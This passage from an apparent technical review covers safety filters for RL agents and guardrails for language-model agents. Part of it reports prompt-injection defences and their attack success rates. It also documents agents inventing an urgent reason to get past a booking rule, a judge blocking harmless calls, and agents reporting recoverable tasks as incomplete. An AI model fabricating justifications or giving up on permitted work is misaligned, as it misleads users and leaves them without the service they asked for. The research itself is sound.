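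*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) avoids the guesses. Its concern is that a critic with the filter in the environment overvalues unsafe proposals, because it credits them with the results of the filter's corrections. A proposal of 20 m/s looks as good as one of 5, which would be disastrous without the filter. In this method, the algorithm consults the critic only about actions that the agents really executed. It then trains the policy to imitate those actions, with a weight proportional to

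$$\exp\big(\beta\,[\,Q(s,u^*) - V(s)\,]\big)$$

where $V(s)$ is a learned estimate of the value of the state and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy favours the better actions. The method gives extra weight to steps where the filter intervened.

If the agent proposes 8 m/s and the vehicle drives at 5 m/s, the policy learns to propose 5. This brings the proposal back to the limit without adding a penalty to the designer's reward. To learn that 3 is better, the agent still has to drive at lower speeds sometimes, but random variation around 5 makes that much more likely than variation around 8.

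### When a fallback replaces the action

Rejecting an action and executing a fallback can remove even more of the learning signal than clamping does. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* that the executed action no longer depends on the policy at all. If the filter switches both chargers off whenever the proposal exceeds the cable's limit, the agent learns nothing about how to divide the power, whereas clamping preserves that information.

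When the action is a single number, replacing a forbidden proposal has one advantage over clamping it. If the filter stops the vehicle whenever the proposal is above 5 m/s, a forbidden proposal earns −9 instead of −4. An agent whose proposals vary around the limit can learn to stay below it. But an agent that proposes speeds around 8 m/s still gets the same result for 7.9 as for 8.1. The sudden drop in reward at the limit also makes the value harder for the critic to learn.

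Cao and colleagues measured the effect on a cart with a pole and found that the agent learned worse the more the fallback controller conflicted with the task. The fallback always steered the cart towards the centre of the track, while the agent had to hold it at the centre, 10 cm away or 20 cm away. For the two off-centre targets, the filter intervened less and less at first, but after about 20,000 steps the improvement stopped and the critic's errors rose sharply.

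Their alternative, AutoSafe, mixes the two actions instead of switching between them:

$$u_{\text{executed}} = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{proposed}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{fallback}}$$

The fallback's share $\lambda$ is zero well inside the safe region and rises to 1 at its boundary. As long as $\lambda$ is below 1, different proposals lead to different executed actions. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and stopping as the fallback, proposals of 6 and 8 m/s become 3.6 and 4.8 m/s. Mixing alone doesn't enforce a speed limit, since a proposal of 20 m/s would become 12 m/s. Safety therefore depends on the fallback taking over completely at the boundary. The agent can't learn from differences between its proposals there either, but it can as it approaches the boundary.

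The agent also learns how sharply $\lambda$ rises. Halfway to the boundary, $\lambda$ is 0.27 with a sharpness of 2 and 0.08 with a sharpness of 5. When the fallback conflicted more with the task, the agent learned a higher sharpness and so relied less on the fallback.

In simulations with five runs per method, AutoSafe had no violations on any of four tasks. On a quadrotor task, its average return was 741, compared with 17.5 for switching to the same kind of fallback. Switching did slightly better on a blood sugar regulation task, with −124 against AutoSafe's −131. The comparison is weaker evidence about clamping, because the barrier filter that Cao and colleagues used allowed hundreds of violations on the quadrotor and thousands on a walking robot.

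Unlike clamping, mixing changes actions that are already within bounds. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a proposal of 3 m/s becomes 1.8 m/s, even though 3 m/s was allowed and was the best speed. The agent then has to learn to propose 5 m/s to move at 3 m/s.

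## Clamping and replacement compared during training and after the filter is removed

Clamping hides the differences between many forbidden proposals, and a fallback action can hide even more of them. But the executed actions also determine which states the agent sees and learns from, so this alone doesn't show which response produces the better agent. In a 2023 benchmark, Krasowski and colleagues were the first to train agents with clamping, replacement and masking on the same tasks.

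The two tasks were balancing a pendulum and holding a simulated quadrotor at a fixed point. The quadrotor moved only in a vertical plane, so each action was two numbers, thrust and tilt. Krasowski and colleagues trained five standard learning algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO) ten times each and gave every filter the same set of safe states. The filters prevented all violations. Without a filter, three of the five algorithms still had violation rates of 94 to 96% on the quadrotor task after training.

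### What the algorithm records

When the filter changes an action, the learning algorithm can record the step with the proposed action, the proposed action and a penalty, or the executed action. It can also store both the penalized proposal and the executed action. Suppose the vehicle with the fragile load proposes 8 m/s and the filter cuts this to 5 m/s. Storing the executed action records the speed the vehicle actually drove, but some algorithms can't use that record properly. PPO is on-policy, which means it improves the current policy using samples of that policy's own choices. If the policy proposes speeds close to 8 m/s and almost never 5, a record of 5 m/s isn't such a sample. TD3, SAC and DQN are off-policy, so they can learn from actions the current policy didn't choose.

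The table below averages Krasowski and colleagues' results over the five algorithms for the trained quadrotor agents with the filter still on. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the percentages are the share of steps where the filter changed the action.

| What the algorithm stored | Clamping | Random allowed action | Fallback action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.24, 37% | −0.18, 8% | −0.23, 20% |
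| Proposed action with a penalty | −0.21, 24% | −0.16, 6% | −0.19, 4% |
| Executed action | −0.27, 44% | −0.25, 36% | not tested |
| Both | −0.24, 30% | −0.24, 17% | not tested |

The penalty gave the best average with every response, even though it was the same amount regardless of the size of the correction.

Storing the executed action instead of the proposed one made PPO worse but not the three off-policy algorithms, a difference hidden by the averages across all four. With clamping, PPO's average reward fell from about −0.33 to −0.44, while the off-policy average rose from −0.18 to −0.15. With random replacement, PPO again did much worse and the others hardly changed. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend using the penalty where possible, and storing the executed action only for off-policy algorithms.

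### Why random replacement did well

In the benchmark's main comparison, replacing out-of-bounds actions with random allowed ones beat clamping on average, with fewer interventions. On a real machine, most engineers would refuse an action by using a fallback controller instead. In the benchmark, a fallback controller scored about the same as clamping when there was no penalty and slightly better when there was one, though for some algorithms the margin was smaller than the variation between runs. The result is therefore much better evidence for using random actions in training than for refusing out-of-bounds actions.

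Krasowski and colleagues point out that clamping moves every forbidden proposal to the edge of the allowed set, so the agent tries the edge far too often and the interior too rarely. Random replacement spreads the replacement actions evenly over the whole allowed set.

Clamping can also leave less room for the next action than replacement does. Suppose the vehicle is 10 m from the line, its filter checks once a second, and the agent keeps proposing 8 m/s. With clamping, the vehicle drives at 5 m/s for a second, which leaves a gap of 5 m and a new limit of 2.5 m/s. Replacement with a random speed between 0 and 5 m/s would, on average, leave a gap of 7.5 m and a limit of 3.75 m/s. After several forbidden proposals in a row, the clamped agent has only a very narrow range of speeds left to try.

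A likely reason for the lower number of interventions is that random replacement reduces the reward an agent can expect from a forbidden proposal. If a parcel vehicle is rewarded for speed and limited to 5 m/s, a proposal of 8 m/s results in 5 m/s under clamping but an average of only 2.5 m/s under random replacement. The agent therefore has a reason to propose a permitted speed such as 4.9 m/s only under random replacement.

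Both tasks favour an agent that stays away from the limits, since the goal is to keep the pendulum upright and the quadrotor hovering in place. Clamping might do better on a task where the best action lies on the limit. The pendulum task was also too easy to distinguish the methods. Almost every version scored between −0.06 and −0.15, and the only clear exceptions were the two PPO versions that clamped actions and stored the executed action.

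It also isn't settled whether a random action or a fallback is the better replacement. Krasowski and colleagues cite an energy management study by Ceusters and colleagues in which the fallback led to better performance than random sampling. But Cao and colleagues found that agents learn worse the more a fallback conflicts with the task, so a result for one fallback controller is weak evidence about another.

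Masking, which rescaled the agent's actions to fit the allowed range, worked well for the pendulum but had mixed results on the quadrotor. There it gave TD3 its best score of any method (−0.16) but gave the continuous version of PPO one of its worst (−0.43). Because the agent's range and the allowed range must share a midpoint, the filter may have to rule out some safe actions. When the agent chooses from a short list of actions, masking needs no such approximation and is easy to implement.

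Krasowski and colleagues advise against clamping unless the developer already has a working barrier function or predictive filter, partly because small numerical errors sometimes left the projection without a solution, so the clamping filter needed a fallback anyway.

### Minimal correction against a backup controller

In 2022, Hamilton and colleagues compared clamping with switching to a backup controller, testing every agent with and without its filter. They had tried to reproduce earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning and found unfair comparisons, such as easier starting positions for the safe agents. When they corrected for these, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

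The study trained 880 agents with PPO or SAC, ten for each of 88 set-ups, and tested each trained agent 100 times. One task was a pendulum. In the other two, a spacecraft had to dock with another in two or three dimensions, under a speed limit that became stricter as it got closer.

Switching to a backup controller worked best overall, provided that engineers had defined the safe states in advance. With clamping, the PPO agents learned to dock earlier in training but needed more experience to reach a high return. In three dimensions, the agents trained with one of the two clamping filters never improved. Hamilton and colleagues explain that a switching filter intervenes only at the last moment, so the agent sees the results of more of its own choices. A clamping filter, they say, keeps pushing the agent away from the limit and produces many near-identical records. This effect of clamping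 is close to action aliasing.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clamping versus replacement, because the two filters also differed in when they intervened. A clamping filter that intervened as late as the switching filter might have left the agent just as much room to explore.

Neither this study nor the one by Krasowski and colleagues tested returning a rejected action to the agent so that it could propose another in the same state. The agent would then learn that the filter had rejected 8 m/s and what happened at 4 m/s, without the filter substituting an action in between. How much this would help is unknown.

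### Agents that come to depend on the filter

An agent depends on its filter if it cannot behave safely or complete its task without it. Hamilton and colleagues found that agents sometimes become dependent, and that chance plays a large part, since agents with identical set-ups but different random seeds differed in their dependence. The clearest case was a group of PPO agents in the two-dimensional docking task, trained without a penalty under a filter that simulated the backup controller at every step. They docked in 92% of attempts with the filter and 34% without it.

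A penalty for interventions made dependence on the filter less likely but didn't rule it out. In the same task, agents that had trained with a penalty docked in 73% of attempts with the filter and in 46% without it. In three dimensions, agents trained with a penalty docked in 89% of attempts with the filter and 92% without it, so they didn't need the filter to dock.

The share of successful attempts can miss dependence entirely. With the other switching filter, for which engineers had defined the safe states in advance, the results for PPO in two dimensions were:

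| Training | Docked with filter | Docked without filter | Violations per attempt without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Filter, executed action stored | 0% | 0% | 18 |

After the filter was removed, agents that had trained with it but without a penalty broke a speed limit at 155 of the 230 steps in an average attempt, though they seemed to manage almost as well as they had with it. They had learned to fly too fast and let the filter slow them down. Agents trained with the penalty broke a limit about once in 700 steps.

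The last row agrees with the benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues, where PPO was the algorithm that did badly with executed actions. The same thing happened in the pendulum task, where PPO agents that had learned from executed actions kept the pendulum upright for all 200 steps with the filter, but for only 65 on average without it.

The second row matters to developers who train only in simulation. Across all their experiments, Hamilton and colleagues found that training with a penalty for violations and no filter was consistently among the best ways to produce an agent that works without a filter. If a simulated crash does no harm, the developer may not need a filter during training. A filter is worth using when the agent learns on a real machine, or when the filter will stay on after training.

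### How large a penalty removes the dependence

Hamilton and colleagues didn't vary the size of the penalty, but Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) did in *Safety Filtering While Training*, using a predictive clamping filter. They trained PPO to fly a simulated quadrotor in a figure of eight within five seconds. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so following the path exactly would break the limit on every lap.

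The agents with a filter also received a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction, and they started every training flight from a state in which the filter could find a safe plan. All agents then flew from the same 100 test positions. A perfect flight would have had a return of 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
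| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

A weight of 1 gave the best return with the filter, but the agent performed very poorly once the filter was removed. A weight of 10 reduced the return with the filter by less than 2% and prevented nearly all of the drop after removal, although results without the filter still varied a lot between runs. A developer who tests the agent only with the filter would have no reason to choose 10 over 1.

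When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues added a filter to agents that had trained without one, the agents' return fell. The filter stopped them from following the path outside the permitted area, and they hadn't learned to fly well within it. But the best agent trained with a filter did only 2% better than the best agent trained without one, so filtering mainly helped during training, where it cut the share of steps with a violation from 82.8% to 0.22%. The remaining violations occurred because the filter could exceed its limits slightly when it found no other solution.

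Each training step took about five times as long with the filter, but agents trained with it needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200. That reduction would matter more on a real drone, where every step takes real time. On a physical quadrotor, the best filtered agent earned 316 out of a possible 375. An agent trained without a filter or a penalty earned 264, and one trained with only a penalty for violations earned 312.

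Even the agents with high penalty weights broke the limits when they flew without the filter. The return of 210.7 in both columns shows that the agent could still follow the path, but it doesn't show that the agent stayed within the limits. The penalty reduced violations, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on.

### Training an agent to manage without its filter

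Some machines can't easily keep their filter. A walking robot has limited computing power and an imprecise estimate of its own position, while a filter for a team of robots may need to know where every one of them is. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, therefore use a clamping filter only in simulation and try to get the agent to absorb its rules. They add this term to the reward:

$$r_{\text{safety}} = \min\big(a^\top u - b,\; 0\big) + \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert u - u^* \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1$$

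Here $u$ is the proposed action, $u^*$ is the executed one, and $a^\top u \ge b$ is the filter's limit. The first part is minus the amount by which the proposal breaks the limit. The rest depends on the size of the correction and is never below −1. If the vehicle proposes 5.5 m/s where the limit is 5, and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the first part is −0.5 and the rest is −0.63. A proposal of 5 m/s or less receives no penalty.

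They tested the method on a simulated point that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or a wall, in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor safety term | not tested | 51.4% |
| Safety term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and safety term | 99.0% | 92.7% |

An agent trained with only the filter did worse once the filter was removed than an agent with no safety training. This makes sense if the filter had kept the agent from ever learning what an obstacle does.

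The table also shows that the safety term accounted for nearly all of the gain in unfiltered success; adding the filter raised success by less than one percentage point. The filter helped more when the point's movement was noisy (91.7% with it, 87.6% without), and it made training faster and safer. Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid robot this way. Without a filter, the robot avoided obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them, and it climbed 30 cm steps that made a robot with ordinary training stumble. These were demonstrations, with no count of successes and failures.

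A penalty can only teach the agent about states that it visits, and a working filter keeps it out of the most dangerous ones. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* adds these missing states during training by placing simulated robots very close to obstacles, walls or each other, and moving towards them. It then computes the filter's action in each state and trains the agent to imitate it. The agent also learns to imitate the actions executed during ordinary training.

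For three robots among four obstacles, and for sixteen robots among two obstacles, the share of episodes with a collision after the filter's removal was:

| Training with the filter | 3 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| Executed actions only | 8.0% | 100% |
| Artificial states only | 0% | 2.0% |
| Executed actions and artificial states | 0% | 7.0% |

All of these agents had trained in teams of three. Most of the safety comes from imitating the filter in the artificial states. Agents that learned only this way were the safest in the larger team, but fewer reached their goals (92.6%, against 99.6% for the combined method) because they had no reward for improving on the simple controller they copied.

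The method also comes with a guarantee for robots that set their speed directly. Let $\bar\nu$ be the most by which the agent ever breaks the filter's condition. If the robot starts in a safe state, then

$$h \ge -\frac{\bar\nu}{\alpha}$$

at all times, where $h$ is the barrier function and $\alpha$ is the factor in the filter's rule. For the vehicle approaching the line, $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the agent never exceeds the filter's speed limit by more than 0.1 m/s, the vehicle never gets more than 20 cm past the line, however long it drives. The developer can then draw the line 20 cm early. Small errors don't add up, because the filter's limit becomes stricter as the gap shrinks. But training keeps the error small only on average, and only in states similar to the ones it covered, so the agent could still make a large mistake somewhere else.

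With local sensing, where each robot detects only what is nearby, the trained agents had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes with one or three robots. In 17 of 18 flights with real quadrotors, every drone reached its goal without contact. The method of Yang and colleagues did much worse in the same simulations, with collisions in 23 to 67% of episodes for three robots that had to accelerate and brake. However, Yang and colleagues designed their method for a single robot and tested it with PPO, while this comparison used SAC and a team of robots. The result may mostly show that a penalty for approaching obstacles works badly in a crowd, where every route takes a robot close to something.

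The filter was removed in this case because of the computation and communication it required. For twenty robots, the joint filter took 16.9 ms per step, a third of the time available, and needed the position of every robot. A trained agent took 0.6 ms and needed no communication.

### Keeping the filter on

*FAITH* takes the opposite approach and makes the filter cheap enough to keep. Its filter is a neural network that corrects each action in a single pass, without a solver. Training adjusts the network to minimise

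$$\lVert u^* - u \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; Q_h(s,u^*) + \delta\big)$$

where $Q_h$ is a learned prediction of the worst harm that will follow, with negative values for safe actions, and $\delta$ is a safety margin. The weight $\lambda$ grows during training until safety takes priority over a small correction. If a safe action exists, the result is close to clamping. If none exists, the second part can't reach zero, and the filter moves towards the action with the least predicted harm.

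The agent trains with this filter in place and receives no penalty when the filter intervenes. The argument for leaving out the penalty is that it would make the agent trade off safety against the task, while the filter can handle safety on its own. The agent only has to learn which proposals lead to good results after correction. An agent trained without the filter couldn't learn this, which is consistent with the loss of return that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured when they added a filter only after training.

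In a simulated walking task, a humanoid with 29 joints stayed safe 99.95% of the time and kept 97% of the return it earned without a filter. After a strong push towards a person, it gave up its balance and fell away from them. The filter relies on learned predictions, so it offers no formal guarantee, unlike a barrier function with a correct model. The developer also has to treat the agent and the filter as one system. Nothing in this training discourages the agent from relying on corrections. Yang and colleagues trained their filter-only agents on the same principle, and those agents failed in more than 60% of layouts once the filter was removed.

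## How language-model agents respond to refusals, explanations and corrected calls

The agents in the training experiments adapted to their filters over many thousands of steps, but a language-model agent can adapt during a task only through the text it reads. The relevant response comes in its next few calls, when it may repeat the blocked action, find another way or give up.

Sankar and colleagues come closest to testing all three responses on the same tasks. They compared refusals with and without explanations while agents were working, and afterwards searched for corrected versions of the calls their LeanGuard filter had denied.

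### How LeanGuard checks a call

For each proposed call, LeanGuard reads relevant facts from the live database, such as who owns an order and whether it has arrived, and combines them with its own log of earlier events. It doesn't count text written by the agent or returned by a tool as evidence.

Many of the rules depend on the log. For example, an agent may cancel a flight only after looking up its details, and may modify an order only once. A rule can require that a condition was true at the previous relevant event, was true at some earlier point, or has stayed true since a particular event. It can also apply to each order separately, so that looking up one order doesn't let the agent change another.

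Sankar and colleagues wrote the rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. They proved that LeanGuard allows a call exactly when a separate mathematical definition of the policy permits it. The proof doesn't show that the rules were written down correctly in the first place, and it assumes that the database is accurate and that every consequential call passes through the filter.

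### Refusals with and without an explanation

The main test used 278 customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark, set in a shop, an airline and a phone company, with a language model playing the customer. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted each task once without a filter, once with a filter that reported only that a call had not gone through, and once with a filter that also listed the broken rules and gave a hint.

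| | No filter | Bare denial | Denial with rules and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | – | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions that later went through | – | 34 | 48 |

The bare denial lowered task completion by 3.8 percentage points, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.007). The denial with the explanation lowered it by 1.8 points, which wasn't significant (p = 0.21). The difference between the two kinds of denial wasn't significant either (p = 0.13), so these results don't establish that explanations help agents complete more tasks.

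The explanation had a clearer effect on recoveries, in which the agent met the missing requirement, for instance by asking the customer to confirm, and then got the call through. It raised the share of denied actions that ended in recovery from 5.5% to 9.1% (p = 0.02). Agents also repeated denied calls less often. The agent's next attempt was the same call, which LeanGuard denied again, after 30% of bare denials and 22% of denials with the explanation.

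Explanations made agents recover from denials more often, but did not make them more likely to complete the task once they had recovered. Whichever kind of denial they got, agents completed about three quarters of the tasks in which they recovered and about 35% of those in which they were denied and never recovered.

The benefit of the filter was also limited on these tasks. In the 1,390 runs without it, Sankar and colleagues found at least 28 in which a forbidden call took effect. There may have been more, since they couldn't check afterwards whether the customer had consented. With LeanGuard there were none. Nearly all of the drop in task completion came from the shop, where the rate fell from 73.9% to 65.3% with bare denials and 66.0% with explanations. One of LeanGuard's shop rules was stricter than the benchmark's own policy and stopped 158 calls, which may account for part of the drop.

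The largest model seems to be an exception, because it completed 75.9% of tasks with bare denials and only 71.2% with explanations. However, in 35 of the 43 tasks that it completed with bare denials but not with explanations, the run with explanations contained no denials, because the simulated customer behaved differently. Variation this large is also a reason for caution about the gains of 2 to 6 points in the other four models.

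Explaining a refusal can't help an agent when nobody can grant the permission it lacks. In a second benchmark, on resistance to attacks, the filter let agents read records but not change them. This reduced the success rate of attacks through the user's instructions from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also reduced the agents' success rate on harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. Most of the tasks they could no longer complete required a booking, a trade or some other change.

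### Searching for a corrected call

The counterpart of clamping in LeanGuard is a search for a small edit that would make a denied call acceptable. If $x$ stands for the arguments of the denied call, the search looks for a replacement $x'$ such that

$$x' \in C, \qquad \text{EditOK}(x, x'), \qquad D(x') = \text{allow}$$

Here $C$ is a list of up to 32 candidate edits, $D$ is LeanGuard's ordinary decision, and EditOK is the condition that an edit preserves the user's intent. The search tries the candidates in order of preference and returns the first that it can prove acceptable. This order replaces the distance measure that a clamping filter needs.

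The system judges intent by two inputs to the search: the EditOK condition and the choice of candidates, which included other payment methods, bills and baggage charges. A proof can show that an edit satisfies the condition, but not that the condition describes what a particular customer wants.

Sankar and colleagues, who ran the search only on recorded denials, first sorted the 1,613 policy denials by what would have fixed them:

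| What the agent needed | Denials |
|---|---|
| A different tool from its own set | 534 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done or not allowed at all | 344 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Different argument values | 252 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |

Editing the call could remedy only the 252 denials over argument values, about 16% of the total. The search found a provably allowed edit for 88 of these (35%), in a median time of two milliseconds. It had no candidates to try for another 47.

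Most of the 88 edits changed the payment method. In 64, the refund went to the original payment method instead of the one the agent had chosen. In 18, the customer paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate. These edits comply with the policy, but a customer who wanted to use up a certificate may not want to pay by card.

There is some evidence that the edits were useful. The agent completed 16 of the 22 tasks in which it later made the corrected call by itself, but only 7 of the other 66. But an agent that finds the right correction may also be better at the rest of the task, so we can't tell from this difference how many of the 66 it would have completed with a correction.

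The two smallest models accounted for 53 of the 88 edits. The largest model had only six denials over argument values, and the search repaired none of them. In this family of models, at least, the better agents rarely made mistakes that an edit could fix.

A live version would also have to handle customer consent. A confirmation covers only the exact call the customer saw, so an edited refund should need a new confirmation. The filter therefore couldn't correct a call that requires confirmation without the customer finding out.

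### Repairs to the form of a call

Developers already correct calls with formatting errors in running systems. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes software that rewrites a faulty call before it reaches the tool, for example by changing the argument name `expression` to `math_expression`. On a benchmark that checks calls for exact correctness, better instructions to the model raised the score by 5.8 percentage points, and combining them with rewriting raised it by 14.2.

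This is good evidence that automatic correction works when the agent could have meant only one thing. That is usually true of a wrong argument name, but it isn't true of a payment over the budget.

Even a repair to the format can change what a call does. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) describes a method that checks each call against the tool's declared inputs and drops any argument the tool doesn't recognise. Suppose an agent adds `max_price: 40` to a purchase, and the tool has no such argument. Dropping it produces a valid call with no price limit. An error message would let the agent look for another way to enforce the limit.

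### Suggesting the exact call

A filter can also work out a correction and leave the agent to carry it out. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents such a filter for tasks governed by a written manual. A language model translates the manual into formal rules once, and the filter checks every call against them. When it blocks a call, it quotes the broken rule and proposes a specific call it would allow. It also reminds the agent of unfinished duties and, up to a call limit, prevents it from ending the task while any remain.

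MENTOR proposes either a missing earlier step or the same call with corrected arguments. It finds the missing step by solving a game like the one used to build the hot-water tank's shield, but it also marks the calls that make progress. To correct the arguments, a solver searches for values that satisfy the rules.

In one task, a user asks for a business-class seat on a 90-minute flight. The manual allows business class on short flights only for an urgent reason, and the user hasn't given one. MENTOR blocks the booking and suggests the same flight in economy. A clamping filter might make this change itself, but with MENTOR the agent receives it as a suggestion and has to issue the new call.

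On this task, agents without a filter often invented an urgent reason for booking business class after the booking tool rejected their request and mentioned that one was required. MENTOR checks the user's original request for the reason, so inventing one doesn't work.

Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with other researchers' filters, including AgentSpec and DynaGuard. AgentSpec enforces fixed rules without suggesting an alternative, while DynaGuard uses a language model to judge each call and explain its verdict. They also tested a second version of MENTOR, which masks words that would lead to a forbidden call and makes words that lead to a useful one more likely. The percentages below are success rates averaged over four sets of tasks.

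| Agent | No filter | AgentSpec | DynaGuard | MENTOR, suggestions | MENTOR, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 33% | 30% | 55% | 57% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47% | 56% | 37% | 72% | 66% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46% | 48% | 34% | 66% | 63% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 62% | 65% | 45% | 68% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57% | not tested | not tested | 69% | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61% | not tested | not tested | 67% | not tested |

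DynaGuard's results show that a wrong explanation can be worse than no filter. In one flight-booking task, it blocked nearly 50 calls in a row, including harmless searches, because it wrongly classified each one as needing the user's confirmation. The agent could not satisfy this nonexistent requirement, so it repeated the same three calls until it ran out of attempts.

AgentSpec is the fairer comparison, because Anand and colleagues generated its rules with the same procedure they used for MENTOR. On the business-class task, AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs, and in five runs the agent never booked a flight. But MENTOR also tracks unfinished duties, and no version of it blocked calls without suggesting others. The table therefore measures the combined effect of MENTOR's features, and the suggestions may account for only part of it.

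An agent can also ignore a correct suggestion. In a game-like medical task, Llama 3.1 tried to give a patient milk without checking which foods were in stock. MENTOR blocked the call and suggested the exact inventory check. The agent made other calls instead, tried the milk again, and left the patient untreated. When masking prevented the agent from writing the forbidden call, it checked the inventory and treated the patient with cheese.

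Across the four sets of tasks, Llama solved 42% of tasks in all five of its runs with masking and 21% with suggestions. The other three open models were more consistent when given suggestions (56 to 62%) than with masking (48 to 49%). Masking also requires access to the model's word-by-word probabilities, which an agent's developer may not have.

### Feedback instead of stopping the agent

The agent itself made most of the mistakes in these tests. When an attacker has planted instructions in a request or a tool's output (prompt injection), a filter must either stop the whole task or let the rest of it continue.

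In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to judge each call an agent proposes. The model reports whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call appears to come from an attack, and how safe the call is, with a short analysis. The agent receives this report and continues, whereas LlamaFirewall, an existing system, ends the task when it detects an attack. Mou and colleagues also ran LlamaFirewall with their own model as the judge, which makes the comparison between stopping an agent and giving it feedback unusually direct.

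| Agent and attack test | Tasks completed: stop | Tasks completed: feedback | Attacks succeeded: stop | Attacks succeeded: feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 20.8% | 42.8% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o, altered request | 2.8% | 18.9% | 5.5% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o, altered tool output | 46.6% | 49.0% | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AgentDojo | 36.5% | 42.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, altered request | 4.0% | 30.0% | 5.8% | 7.3% |
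| Qwen2.5 14B, altered tool output | 50.0% | 58.1% | 6.5% | 7.0% |

With feedback, agents completed more tasks in every row, but slightly more attacks also succeeded. LlamaFirewall also filtered incoming text, so its results didn't depend only on the judge's model.

The content of the feedback also mattered. For Qwen2.5 under attacks through tool output, the full report reduced successful attacks from 86.5% to 7.0%. A safety rating alone from the same judge reduced them only to 26.0%, and the agent completed hardly more tasks than it did without a filter.

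In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe TRIAD, a framework in which a judge can let an agent's action proceed, return it with an explanation so that the agent can revise its plan, or have the agent refuse the whole task. Revision is for legitimate requests that have picked up a harmful instruction, and refusal is for requests that were harmful to begin with.

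TRIAD's judge was trained on 5,288 recorded runs, each labelled with the right choice and an explanation. Averaged over four agents and two kinds of injection, attacks succeeded in 10.4% of cases with TRIAD, down from 74.5% without it, while completion of the user's task rose from 28.5% to 68.6%. The agent could revise a plan up to three times, but in more than 93% of the cases where the judge requested a revision, it reached a final verdict after one.

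This result depended on the judge's training as well as its three options. When the same model acted as judge without that training, attacks succeeded even less often, in about 5.5% of cases, but the agents completed only 26% of the tasks. The untrained judge refused many requests that it could have returned for revision. Training made it return requests more often, so the agents completed many more tasks, but somewhat more attacks succeeded.

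Both studies favour feedback, but they differ on how well ToolSafe works. When Sun and colleagues tested it against attacks delivered through tool output, a Qwen3 agent completed 16% of tasks and a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent 10%, with frequent refusals. They suggest that ToolSafe's hints are too generic to guide the agent back to the original task. Mou and colleagues used different agents and scoring, so the results aren't directly comparable.

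A judge trained on attacks may also miss ordinary breaches of company policy, and the agent can't recover from a mistake that the judge doesn't flag. Sankar and colleagues ran ToolSafe on their customer-service tasks, and a forbidden call took effect in 22 of 1,390 runs, compared with 28 without a filter, a difference that could be due to chance.

### When guidance makes an agent stop

More detailed guidance doesn't always lead to more persistence. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) gave agents a small job on GitLab, a platform for software projects. The agents had to read some files, create an issue, write a report and verify the result. The test software interrupted them with faults such as temporary server errors and rate limits, which block further requests for a few seconds. These are tool failures rather than policy denials, but the agent must similarly choose whether to try again,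 investigate or stop.

An agent that tried to finish with steps missing could receive one more turn, with either a neutral message inviting it to continue or a guided message. The guided message listed the unfinished steps, then told the agent to report the task as incomplete if any required step remained blocked.

GPT-4o mini completed 142 of 216 tasks with the neutral message and 124 with the guided one. In all 20 tasks that it completed only with the neutral message, the obstacle was a rate limit lasting one or five seconds. The guided agent still had its tools but called none of them and reported the task incomplete. The final instruction is a likely cause, although Gupta's follow-up tests couldn't confirm this.

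The effect also appeared in a separate study with a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, where 17 tasks succeeded only with the neutral message and none succeeded only with the guided one. All 17 involved bursts of server errors. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini showed no clear difference. All the tasks belonged to three closely related families, so the evidence is narrower than the number of runs suggests. If each family counts as a single observation, the result for GPT-4o mini is no longer significant (p = 0.25).

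Gupta later added more information to the guidance about what had already happened and what to do next. On six new but related tasks, GPT-4o mini reached the correct result in 161 of 192 runs with the revised guidance, compared with 142 with neutral feedback. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 already completed almost every recoverable case, so there was little left for the revised guidance to improve.

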